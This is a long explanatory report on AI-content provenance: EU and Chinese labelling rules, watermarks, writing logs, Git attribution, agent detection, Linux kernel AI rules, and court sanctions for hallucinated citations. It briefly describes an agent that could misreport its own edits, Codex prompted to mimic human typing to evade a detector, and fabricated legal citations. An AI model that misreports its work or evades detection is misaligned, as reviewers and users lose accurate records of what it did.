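A screenshot copies a picture's pixels but not its metadata. Many websites also discard metadata when they compress uploaded pictures. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. That test is over a year old and used a single video, so it can't establish how often platforms lose metadata in general, but it shows that support from camera makers and AI companies achieves little if the platforms don't preserve and display the record.

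One remedy is to watermark the picture with an identifier and keep a copy of the manifest in an online store. If a platform discards the metadata, a checker can read the identifier from the pixels and retrieve the copy. Somebody has to keep the store running. The checker also has to judge whether the picture is still the same one, because the compressed version will no longer match the hash.

Text loses its metadata even more easily. A Word file or PDF of the 1,000-word article could carry a manifest, but pasting the text into an email or web form would leave the manifest behind.

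### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four transparency duties. Some apply to providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name. The others apply to deployers, who use AI systems professionally. A newspaper that publishes the edited photograph is a deployer, but its picture editor does not count as a separate deployer because they are an employee. Purely personal use is exempt.

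| Duty | Who has it | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market by then |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deep fakes and some published text | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

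Only the duty to mark output from older systems was postponed. The European Commission originally proposed a grace period until 2 February 2027 (CMS, *Digital omnibus on AI*), but the final law ended it on 2 December 2026, and all four duties now apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) identifies that law as Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

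According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the duties do not cover output that was already available before 2 August, so nobody has to mark it retroactively.

### Which edits count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets Article 50, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. Under the guidelines, content that mixes human and AI material counts as synthetic, so a provider can't leave its output unmarked just because a person supplied the outline. But providers don't have to mark standard editing, or changes that don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

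For pictures, the exempt changes include minor cropping, small colour corrections, removing dust spots and blurring faces. Removing an object or a person requires a mark if it changes the meaning of the picture. Removing the police van would almost certainly require one, because the picture would no longer show that police were at the demonstration. Removing a litter bin probably would not.

The rule depends on both the use of AI and the change of meaning. If the van had stood at the edge of the photograph and the editor had cropped it out by hand, the picture would mislead readers just as much, but Article 50 would not apply. A C2PA manifest would still record the crop.

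Grammar correction and light polishing of text are exempt from marking, but summaries and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning are not. The European Commission also exempts translation, so the provider doesn't have to mark the researcher's paper translated from Portuguese, although a provider that watermarks everything will mark it anyway.

Source code is also exempt, including comments that form an integral part of it. The stated reason is that the duty is meant to help people recognise AI content, and code is meant for computers to run. The exemption is reasonable for preventing deception, but it leaves out a field where AI does most of the drafting. Companies that want to know which code an agent wrote have to rely on their own records.

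### Two layers for most media, one for plain text

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, published on 10 June 2026) explains how to comply with the marking rules. According to the code, no single technique is good enough for images, audio, video or "containerised" text, such as text in a PDF or Word file. Signatories must therefore mark these with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata can hold more detail, and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

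The metadata only has to record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The Code encourages signatories to add the name of the system and its provider, the time, and the type of change, such as object removal. The European Commission confirms that providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain, so a compliant mark on the photograph could be much shorter than its C2PA history. However, signatories must make their best efforts to preserve metadata already in a file, so an AI tool should not discard the camera's manifest when it removes the van.

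Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, has no file structure to hold metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Web pages are hard to classify as free-form or containerised text, because the Code's glossary puts text in HTML files in one category and text shown on a website in the other.

The duty to watermark free-form text begins at 200 tokens, because shorter passages often can't carry a reliable signal. The 1,000-word article is well above that threshold if the model drafts it in one go. But a person who asks for it one short paragraph at a time could collect 750 words of AI text in replies that the Code doesn't require the provider to watermark. Many providers will probably watermark short replies anyway, since the usual methods work token by token.

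Marks must also survive typical changes as far as is technically feasible. For text, the listed changes include swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. Simple synonym swaps can defeat OpenAI's watermark, so this requirement is currently weak for text.

Signatories may also log output, which means storing exact copies and checking a suspect text against them. Logging could identify the model's 600 untouched words even if they were in passages too short for a watermark test. Bontcheva and colleagues make it optional because of its cost and the privacy risks, and don't accept it as a substitute for the required marks. The log may cover only output, and the Code creates no general commitment to keep prompts, so the log would contain the model's draft but not the person's outline or instructions.

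### What a detection result can include

A mark is useful only if people can check for it, so the Code also requires signatories to offer a free detector. The detector must show whether each result is based on metadata, a watermark or another technique. Users can download a signed copy of the result, with a time stamp and a hash of the content tested. This would help a student show later which version of an essay a teacher had checked.

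Results may also state what proportion of the content AI generated or changed, and where. This is realistic for a picture if the metadata lists the altered region, but watermark tests cannot reliably provide this detail for plain text. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest showing it only to some users, because it may confuse the general public.

Access to text detectors is more limited. The European Commission states that anyone who may see AI content should have a way to detect it. But until the methods improve, the Code lets signatories restrict watermark detection for free-form text to verified experts, such as fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both do so. The restriction reduces the risk that people will misread a weak result, but it also prevents ordinary readers from checking articles as they can check pictures.

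Because each company has its own detector, the Code also requires signatories, by 2 February 2027, to adopt a way of directing a query to the right one. This could be a publicly readable signal in the content that identifies the detector to use.

### Who has signed, and who passes the marks on

Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission (2026) and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Supervisors will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

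By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed. The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section for deployers had 219, among them Lufthansa, Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites. Adobe, Midjourney and xAI were not on the providers' list, although that doesn't mean they are breaking the law.

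These figures count promises to mark files, so they don't show how many files are actually marked. They also leave out distribution platforms, where metadata is most often lost. A platform that only distributes other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer of the AI system that made it, so Article 50 doesn't oblige it to preserve marks, though the European Commission strongly encourages it to. Very large platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks such as disinformation, which may lead them to preserve marks. An AI company can therefore comply fully even if the first platform to receive its file deletes the signed metadata and leaves only the watermark.

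### Labels that people can see

Deployers must label deep fakes in a way that people notice without special software, even if the content already carries machine-readable marks. The AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Content can meet this definition even if the publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

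The European Commission considers that removing a passer-by from the background of an image may be too minor an edit to make it a deep fake, but it is stricter about substantial AI edits to journalistic images. The newspaper would therefore need to label the demonstration photograph. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical have a lighter duty, so a film can disclose its deep fakes in the credits.

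The Code comes with free icons in three versions, and deployers may use an equivalent label of their own. The "AI generated" icon is for fully AI-generated content, the "AI modified" icon is for content that AI has partly changed, and the third icon reads only "AI", to which the deployer can add details. In user tests in several EU countries, icons with explicit wording were clearer and easier to notice. But the Code only encourages deployers to distinguish generated from modified content, and a plain "AI" label is enough.

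"AI modified" suits the photograph, which a person made and a model then changed. Neither icon quite suits the 1,000-word article, which a model wrote and a person then edited. The article is not fully AI-generated, but "modified" suggests that a person wrote it and AI altered it. The Code lets deployers label only the AI-made part of a text, which would be more accurate if the 600 words the person left unchanged were all in one place.

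### When reviewed text needs no label

Article 50 requires deployers to label AI-generated or manipulated text only if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. An AI-written fantasy novel doesn't need a label. Text on public matters doesn't need one either if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

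This exception could cover the 1,000-word article if it were about, for example, a town's water supply. The European Commission expects somebody with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, and treats fact-checking as the minimum. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system review the text is not enough. The publisher must also make it easy to find the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible. If the author asked a model to rewrite the conclusion after the editor had approved the article, the exception would no longer apply.

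Medical journals want authors to take responsibility and also disclose AI use, while EU law accepts responsibility in place of disclosure. Readers therefore can't infer that a person wrote an unlabeled article, since a model may have drafted all of it before an editor checked it. The exception doesn't cover pictures, so the newspaper must label its edited photograph even if the editor reviewed it carefully.

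A regulator would find it hard to tell whether a particular review took place. Under the Code, publishers without established editorial procedures must name who holds editorial responsibility and describe the measures and staff they devote to review. Bontcheva and colleagues state that these publishers don't have to document individual reviews. Two websites could therefore have identical policies even if one checks every claim and the other approves fifty AI-written articles an hour. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies already subject to professional standards can apply their existing procedures.

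The case against requiring a record of each review is based on press freedom. Under the Code, this commitment must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalists' sources. A record of which claims an editor checked, and with whom, could expose a confidential source if an authority demanded the record. It could also give officials a pretext to question editorial decisions, and small newsrooms would have more paperwork for every article.

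This is a strong argument against news organisations keeping detailed records, but they could still keep brief ones. An editor could record the date, their name and a hash of the approved version without revealing anything about sources. The record would identify who approved the article and expose any later change to the text, though it would not prove that the editor had read it carefully.

The argument is much weaker for other publishers. The European Commission gives the example of a listed company that publishes an AI-generated sustainability report after its compliance staff have reviewed it. Such a company rarely has confidential sources to protect, and its staff probably document other checks already. The Code could have required a short record from companies like this without requiring one from the press, but it lets all signatories decide whether to record more about a review. A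 careful publisher would record more anyway, because it may have to defend what it published.

### China's rules

China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU duties. They also combine marks for people with marks for software. Services must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead the public, and file metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that produced it. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

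The largest difference is that Chinese platforms have to check uploaded files for the metadata and, if they find it, tell the public that the content is AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. Unlike a plain "AI" icon, these three labels show readers how strong the evidence is.

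Chinese users must also declare AI-generated content when they post it, and the Measures have no exception like the EU's for text that an editor has reviewed. A user can ask an AI service for a version without a visible label, but the service must then make the user's labelling duty clear and keep a log for at least six months. The demonstration photograph would be more likely to keep its label on a Chinese platform if its metadata were still intact at upload.

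## Records kept while writing and coding

Signed metadata can list the programs that changed a file, but it rarely shows what a person asked a model for or what they typed themselves. Software can record both during the work, but often they can't be recovered afterwards. In the editor that Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) built for *Who Owns the Text?*, an AI suggestion appears in light grey and turns black once the writer accepts it, so it then looks like the writer's own text.

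### From keystrokes to a certificate

Humanly, the writing platform that Zhu and colleagues built, keeps a timed log of the writer's typing, pasting, prompts and accepted suggestions. It sorts these events under 27 labels. Eight concern AI help, so a reader can tell a grammar fix from a pasted chatbot reply. Other labels cover formatting, text selections, and the writer leaving and returning to the page. Five labels are warning signs that the software calculates from the other events, such as text that accumulates unusually fast or has no recorded source.

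Humanly turns the log into a certificate in four steps:

1. Whoever sets the task chooses the rules. They can switch the AI assistant off, allow it only for polishing or only for chat, or allow both. They can also block pasting or set a time limit.
2. The writer works in Humanly's editor under those rules and submits the text.
3. The platform closes the log and calculates how much of the final text the writer typed, pasted or got from the AI. It signs the main results with a private key.
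4. A teacher, editor or member of the public opens the certificate through a link. They can read the rules and the log, replay the writing, and use a public key to check that nobody has changed the signed results.

As with signed file metadata, a valid signature doesn't show that the record is complete. Humanly is also open source, so a writer could run a copy on their own server and control the signing key. A careful reader would want the certificate to come from a server the writer doesn't control.

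### Testing Humanly

Zhu and colleagues ran a user study with three groups of 30 people. One group set up writing tasks, another wrote, and the third read certificates. All three rated the system from 1 to 5. The readers gave the highest scores, 4.34 for ease of use and 4.36 for fairness and trust. The writers averaged 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety about being recorded, and some were uneasy about how much the software logged.

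The readers worked from prepared screenshots, and the study did not test whether they could spot a writer who had broken the rules. Their high trust is therefore a good result only if the certificates are reliable.

The second test concerned AI agents that can operate a computer. These agents can type an essay into the editor key by key, and a simple log would record it as typing. Humanly therefore includes a program that uses the rhythm of the keystrokes and the pattern of edits to estimate whether a person was typing. Zhu and colleagues gave the same English-exam question to people and to OpenAI's Codex, and in some sessions prompted Codex to behave like a human. The program flagged 17 of the 20 agent sessions and none of the 17 human ones. Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the same logs without special training, flagged 18 agent sessions but also one human session.

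These results are promising, but the test was small. Even if the program's actual false positive rate were 16%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false positives among 17 people. The program also looks only for automated typing, and was not built to catch a person who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it in by hand.

### What a log of the 1,000-word article would show

Suppose the person wrote the 1,000-word article in an editor like this one. The log might look as follows.

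| Time | Logged event | What it adds to the finished text |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:25 | Person types an outline | The argument was in the document before the model wrote anything |
| 9:26 | Person sends the outline and asks for a draft | What the model had to work from |
| 9:27 | Editor inserts the model's 750 words | Which words the model supplied |
| 9:40–10:20 | Person rewords 150 of them | How the model had worded those passages |
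| 10:20–11:10 | Person types 250 words of their own | Sentences the person tried and dropped |
| 11:10–11:30 | Person leaves the editor and returns | Only that they were away |

Unlike a detector or watermark test, the log would identify exactly which 600 words the person left unchanged, and it would show the outline.

The log is weaker evidence of where the argument came from, because the person may have copied it from another chatbot before 9:00. The twenty minutes away from the editor are equally ambiguous, because the person could have been checking facts or asking a different model.

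A log can sometimes show that nobody checked the text. If the person had submitted the article one minute after the model's draft appeared, they could not have read 750 words carefully, let alone verified them. A long interval doesn't show that someone did check the text, because a document can stay open for two hours while its author is away.

### Tracing words back to requests

Xiao's Reactant, from September 2026, records less about the writer and more about the AI's edits. The writer puts a short tagged note, such as "edit: shorten", in the document next to the passage it concerns. An agent then carries out the notes one at a time. Because Reactant works on the file itself, writers can keep using their usual editor, and the record continues if they switch to another company's agent.

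After each edit, the agent must submit a list of what it changed. In Xiao's example, a sentence begins "We recieved report from the the editor", and the agent reports that it changed "recieved" to "received", added a "the" before "report" and deleted the repeated "the". Reactant checks this list against the saved versions and accepts it only if the reported edits, together with the unchanged words, produce exactly the new text. It then links each new word to the request behind it and, where the agent changed an existing word, to the earlier wording.

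The check catches impossible accounts of an edit but can miss misleading ones. For example, an agent could replace a sentence with an unrelated one and report that it had reworded the original. The check would accept this report because the two versions are consistent with either account.

Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about Reactant and traced one passage of the introduction. Clicking on the word "faster" in a claim about faster editing shows the request that produced it, which told the agent to leave out the name of a cited paper and explain how the point agreed with earlier findings. Previous requests had asked for the paragraph, added the citation, and replaced a reference to a demonstration with one to the original paper. A coauthor could see that the argument came before its source and might then check whether the source supports it.

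The whole introduction's history has 62 saved states. Of these, 38 came from requests to an agent, one was the starting text, and 23 were changes made outside Reactant. Reactant can't distinguish outside changes that the author typed from those pasted from another chatbot. It would therefore be a poor record of the 150 words that the person reworded by hand in the 1,000-word article. A keystroke log would be much better for those words, while Reactant would be better for explaining a series of AI edits.

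Three experienced researchers used Reactant for over four months, each making at least 100 requests. One found a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student and traced it to a vague instruction, which had also led the agent to change a second file. These are accounts from Xiao's colleagues, not a controlled trial, but they suggest people may value such records for understanding a text as well as for proving who wrote it.

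### Commercial tools, and what all of them miss

Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text in the applications it supports, and produces a report and a replay that the writer can share. Turnitin Clarity gives students a place to write under rules their instructor sets. Zhu and colleagues compared Humanly with these two products and five others, using the companies' public documentation. All seven offered a replay, but only Grammarly and Turnitin logged AI help. They found no cryptographic signature in any of the seven.

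A tool that doesn't use its own records can misidentify text it generated. GPTZero's browser extension includes an AI writing assistant and a separate AI detector. When Zhu and colleagues generated text with the assistant in June 2026, the detector rated it as human. This was a single informal check, but GPTZero's software had supplied the text and could have identified it from a record of the assistant's output.

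A writing log only records what happens in the software that keeps it. Humanly, for example, can record that a writer left the page but not which website or device they used. A writer could dictate or retype a chatbot's answer, and the log would look similar to that of an honest writer typing up a draft from paper. A teacher who treats smooth, uninterrupted typing as proof of cheating would therefore accuse some honest writers.

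Recording also has drawbacks for the writer. A full replay exposes abandoned sentences, spelling mistakes and working hours, which few people would choose to show an employer. Zhu and colleagues recommend telling writers in advance what the software logs, who can see it and how long it is kept, and warn against using certificates as automatic verdicts. Students whose school requires a log also have to write in the approved editor. Voluntary logs avoid most of these problems, but if they became common, readers might suspect anyone who didn't have one.

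### Who a commit names

Programmers have kept process records for decades. Most projects use Git, a program that stores every saved set of changes as a commit. Each commit has a message and the name and email address of an author, which Git normally takes from the computer's settings without checking who was typing.

According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), an AI agent can identify itself in a commit either by appearing as an author or co-author or by adding a line such as "Generated by: Claude" at the end of the commit message. Programmers call these closing lines trailers. The usual trailer for a second contributor begins with "Co-authored-by".

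The trailers are optional. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code users can replace its trailer with any text and that Cursor users can switch theirs off. Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's trailer in three consecutive releases of its code editor. A rise or fall in the number of marked commits may therefore reflect a new default rather than a change in how people work.

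A missing trailer is ambiguous for the same reason. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, therefore treated "Agent: none" as a statement that a person did the work, and a missing trailer as undeclared. This is a simple improvement, although it still relies on people to answer honestly.

### 788 marked commits out of 2,778

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate part of the proof of MIP* = RE into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of code. The MIP* = RE theorem implies that a checker who questions two powerful provers sharing quantum entanglement can confirm a "yes" answer to any problem for which some computer search would find one, however long the search took. The translated part concerns a test of whether two provers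 who can't communicate are giving answers that fit a common polynomial.

Agents wrote all the Lean code and made every commit. The Git history suggests something quite different.

| How Git recorded the commit | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under an agent's account | 464 | 16.7% |
| Under a person's account, with an agent as co-author | 324 | 11.7% |
| Under a person's account, with no mention of an agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |
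| Total | 2,778 | 100% |

Only 788 commits (28.4%) carry any sign of an agent, because the researchers at first ran agents on their own computers, where Git was set up to record commits under the researcher's name. The team gave the agents separate accounts and co-author trailers only later. Nearly three quarters of the record is therefore misleading, even without any attempt to hide the agents' work.

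The project's GitHub discussions have the same problem. GitHub lists 782 replies to review comments under ordinary user accounts, but agents posted all of them using the researchers' logins.

The commits also don't show what people did contribute. The researchers set the goals, decided what to do when the formal proof and the published one disagreed, and checked that the final theorem meant what it should. In one disagreement, the published theorem required a certain number to be at least *md*, but the formal proof needed it to be at least 400*md*. The project has 25 notes on such disagreements. Those notes are a better guide to the human contribution than the author field, which credits people with code they didn't write.

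An outsider could not have worked out the true figure from Git. Lu and colleagues disclosed it, which was easy because the answer was "all of it". In a project where people and agents had each written part of the code under the same name, even the people involved might be unable to tell later who wrote which part.

### Recognising agents by their habits

Researchers have tried to identify unattributed coding agents from the way they work. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, studied 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using 41 features such as the length of commit messages and how changes were spread across files. A classifier identified the right agent with an average F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that combines precision (the share of its labels that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). But Claude Code's pull requests made up 1.4% of the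 data, and the classifier found only 57% of them. Because every example came from an agent, the study could not show whether the method distinguishes agents from people.

Ghaleb's follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), added 6,618 pull requests labeled as human and removed the agents' names, trailers and templates. It separated AI from human work with an F1 of 0.89 when the two classes were equally common. Nearly all the evidence came from how the agents described their changes, and the code added very little. At least 5% of the pull requests labeled as human contained a statement that an agent had helped, so some labels were wrong.

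Horikawa and colleagues ran a harder and more realistic test in October 2026. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 projects, some from before AI assistants existed. They hid the signatures of five agents and tested detectors on projects that were not in the training data. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector ranked them correctly 85.9% of the time.

Marked agent commits made up only 5.9% of the commits in the test, or about 590 in every 10,000. The best detector would find about 293 of them but would also flag about 590 commits with human labels, so only a third of its flags would be correct.

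Agents may have made some of the commits counted as errors. Horikawa and colleagues had to label a commit as human if it carried no recognised sign of an agent. Under that rule, the 1,990 unmarked commits in the MIP* = RE project would count as human. The detector's true precision could therefore be higher than one third, but how much higher can't be determined from the study.

The detectors relied mainly on wordiness. In a typical project, the median commit message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, one of their main detectors did barely better than chance on Claude Code, ranking 54.3% of pairs correctly. A user could remove most of the signal by asking the agent for shorter messages.

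Detectors also performed poorly on agents missing from their training data. A detector trained without Claude Code commits found only 0.5% of them at the threshold chosen using other agents. For Copilot, performance fell over ten months and then recovered without any retraining, apparently because the standard phrases in its messages became rarer and then common again. The evidence supports Horikawa and colleagues' conclusion that detectors can help maintainers decide which commits to look at first but can't replace a record made at the time.

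### Attribution for single lines

Even an accurate trailer describes a whole commit, so if an agent wrote 600 lines and a person wrote 250, one trailer covers all 850. Git's "blame" command lists the last commit that changed each line, but, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether a person, an AI or both made the change.

Agent Trace is a proposed format for recording which lines of code came from an AI, which model produced them, and which conversation led to them. The company behind the Cursor coding tool published it in January 2026, with help from Cognition and Google's Jules team, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*. The format is meant to work with any company's agent. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is still labelled version 0.1.0 and a request for comments. It leaves open where projects should store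 the traces, so two tools could both follow it and be unable to find each other's records.

*Tracybot* (2026) applies a similar idea inside Microsoft's code editor. It highlights lines that a model wrote, and a programmer can click on one to see the prompts and replies that produced it. If several requests changed the line, the latest appears first. Tracybot stores this information in notes kept separately from the commit, so adding a note doesn't alter the commit.

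Labeling code line by line requires a rule for when an edited AI line becomes a human one. Tracybot keeps the AI label if the programmer only reformats the line or renames something in it. That is sensible for small changes, but larger edits raise the same difficulty as the 150 reworded words in the article. A format that kept both the original and the edited line would let readers apply their own rule.

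### Who signs for code in Linux

Contributors to the Linux kernel have long had to end each patch with a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, ensure that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug may prepare the patch but must never send it.

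The Linux kernel still has its rule on signing but has dropped its rule on disclosure. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces both rules to a meeting of maintainers in late 2025. From Linux 7.0, contributors who used AI were expected to add an "Assisted-by" tag. The earlier kernel documentation asked them to name the agent and the model version.

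Some developers disliked giving AI companies what they regarded as free advertising. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated a proposal to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". He said at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, suggested adding what the model was used for, such as design, code or tests. Reviewers would probably have learned more from that than from the model's name.

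In October the kernel developers decided to drop the requirement. According to a report by the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but contributors can explain this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. The early November copy of the rules no longer has a section on the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Torvalds, who created Linux, also opposes banning AI tools.

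A cover letter reaches the people who review the patch, and most of them may need nothing more. It is less useful to someone investigating a fault years later, because the explanation is no longer attached to the commit. The blog LPAR objects that nobody will then be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code caused the fault. The criticism is fair, although the tags were already unreliable if maintainers deleted them. LPAR also argues that without the tags nobody could claim US copyright in Linux or enforce its licence. That goes too far, because the kernel still contains decades of human-written code, but the missing records could make it harder to say which newer parts are protected.

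The sign-off line on every patch names a person who has accepted responsibility for it, however much of the code a model wrote. Git's author field doesn't establish that the person named has accepted responsibility, and on most of the commits in the MIP* = RE project it showed only whose computer or login the agent had used.

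## Accountability for AI-assisted work and the effects of disclosure

A lawyer who signs a US court filing, much like a programmer who signs off on a Linux patch, is responsible for all of it, however much a model wrote. If the 1,000-word article were a legal brief, its signer would be as responsible for a false citation in the model's 600 words as for one in their own 250.

Courts have applied this rule to AI more visibly than most other institutions have. Language models sometimes invent court decisions or misdescribe real ones (hallucinations), and judges and opposing lawyers can check for these errors by looking up the decisions.

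### The signature covers the whole filing

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find court decisions to counter this argument, and it made several up. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing under penalty of perjury. According to the judge's sanctions ruling, *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), LoDuca had reviewed the filing for style and grammar but had read none of the decisions it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

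Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find seven of the decisions, but neither man withdrew the filing. When the court ordered copies, they submitted excerpts of the invented opinions. One opens with a wrongful-death claim and then describes a passenger who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Schwartz had already searched for its full text and failed to find it. Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023) reports that he also ordered them to notify their client and every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

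Lawyers can be sanctioned for inaccurate citations even when most of a filing is correct. *Beyond the Mirage*, a publication of the New York State Bar Association, describes the *LeTennier* appeal, in which counsel told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the rest.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the rule most fully in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026). Two immigration lawyers had filed briefs that cited invented cases, misattributed quotations and seriously misdescribed real cases. The court held that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file such a brief, not while researching or drafting it. It generally doesn't matter whether an invented case came from an AI tool or from the lawyer's "own natural intelligence".

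### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains the most widely cited count of court decisions involving AI-invented material. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material, so it misses errors that nobody noticed.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 decisions involving AI hallucinations as of 23 November 2026, up from about 712 in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). Most of the people responsible were representing themselves, but more than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

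The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline to better AI models and tools. However, the 2026 figures total 1,390, so the other 944 decisions in the database date from earlier years. That is over 200 more than the entire database held at the end of December. Charlotin evidently finds many decisions months after courts issue them, and late additions on that scale could erase the decline.

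England and Wales have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 affected cases in judgments published this year. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a tracker that also includes suspected cases from across the UK reached 100 in October.

Errors that are harder to see may also be replacing invented cases. The Ninth Circuit considers misdescriptions of real cases potentially more dangerous in the long run, because finding them requires a close reading of the source. It cites tests from 2024 in which two specialist legal tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of questions. The tools have probably improved since then, but Hicks describes newer research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions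 that a court had since set aside.

### What judges ask about checking

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements from one reply brief. The cases it cited were real, but the brief claimed, for example, that a court had reversed a sanctions award that it had upheld.

The judges asked the lawyer when she had learned of the errors, which sources had produced them, whether she had used AI, and how she had verified the citations. She replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and named several legal databases. The judges read the case summaries in those databases and found none of the quotations. Because she never described how she had verified the brief's factual statements, they concluded that she hadn't, and she had to pay $2,500.

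The Ninth Circuit requires a lawyer who signs a filing to confirm, as a bare minimum, that each cited case and quotation exists and that the case discusses the issue at hand. The lawyer must then read the case and judge whether it supports the argument.

Software can help with the first step. Hicks describes a free service that checks citations against its collection of more than 18 million, but the service can't tell whether a real case supports the point it's cited for. Having another AI check a draft doesn't replace reading the cases either. In the California case *Noland*, a lawyer had ChatGPT improve his drafts and then ran them through other AI platforms to look for errors, according to *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list kept by the legal-software company Vaquill. Even so, 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

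The table shows who had checked what in six US cases, using details from the rulings and from Vaquill.

| Case | What the signers had checked | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Style and grammar | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| *Wadsworth* (2025) | Two of the three lawyers hadn't reviewed the filing | $3,000 for the drafter, who was also removed from the case; $1,000 for each of the other two |
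| *Fletcher* (2026) | Nothing the court could identify | $2,500 |
| *Farris* (2026) | Counsel left the checking to staff | No pay for the appeal; removal from the case |
| *Lnu* (2026) | The brief, but not its citations | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
| *Withers* (2026) | Local lawyers hadn't reviewed the filings | $1,000 each and disqualification; heavier penalties for the two lawyers who used AI |

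Some judges now expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well. Currier (2026) quotes an ABA Journal report that courts have admonished lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' filings. In their answering brief in *Lnu*, the government's lawyers had not pointed out the invented cases. Lawyers who find such errors can sometimes recover the cost. A New York judge ordered one attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

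### From disclosing AI use to verifying the result

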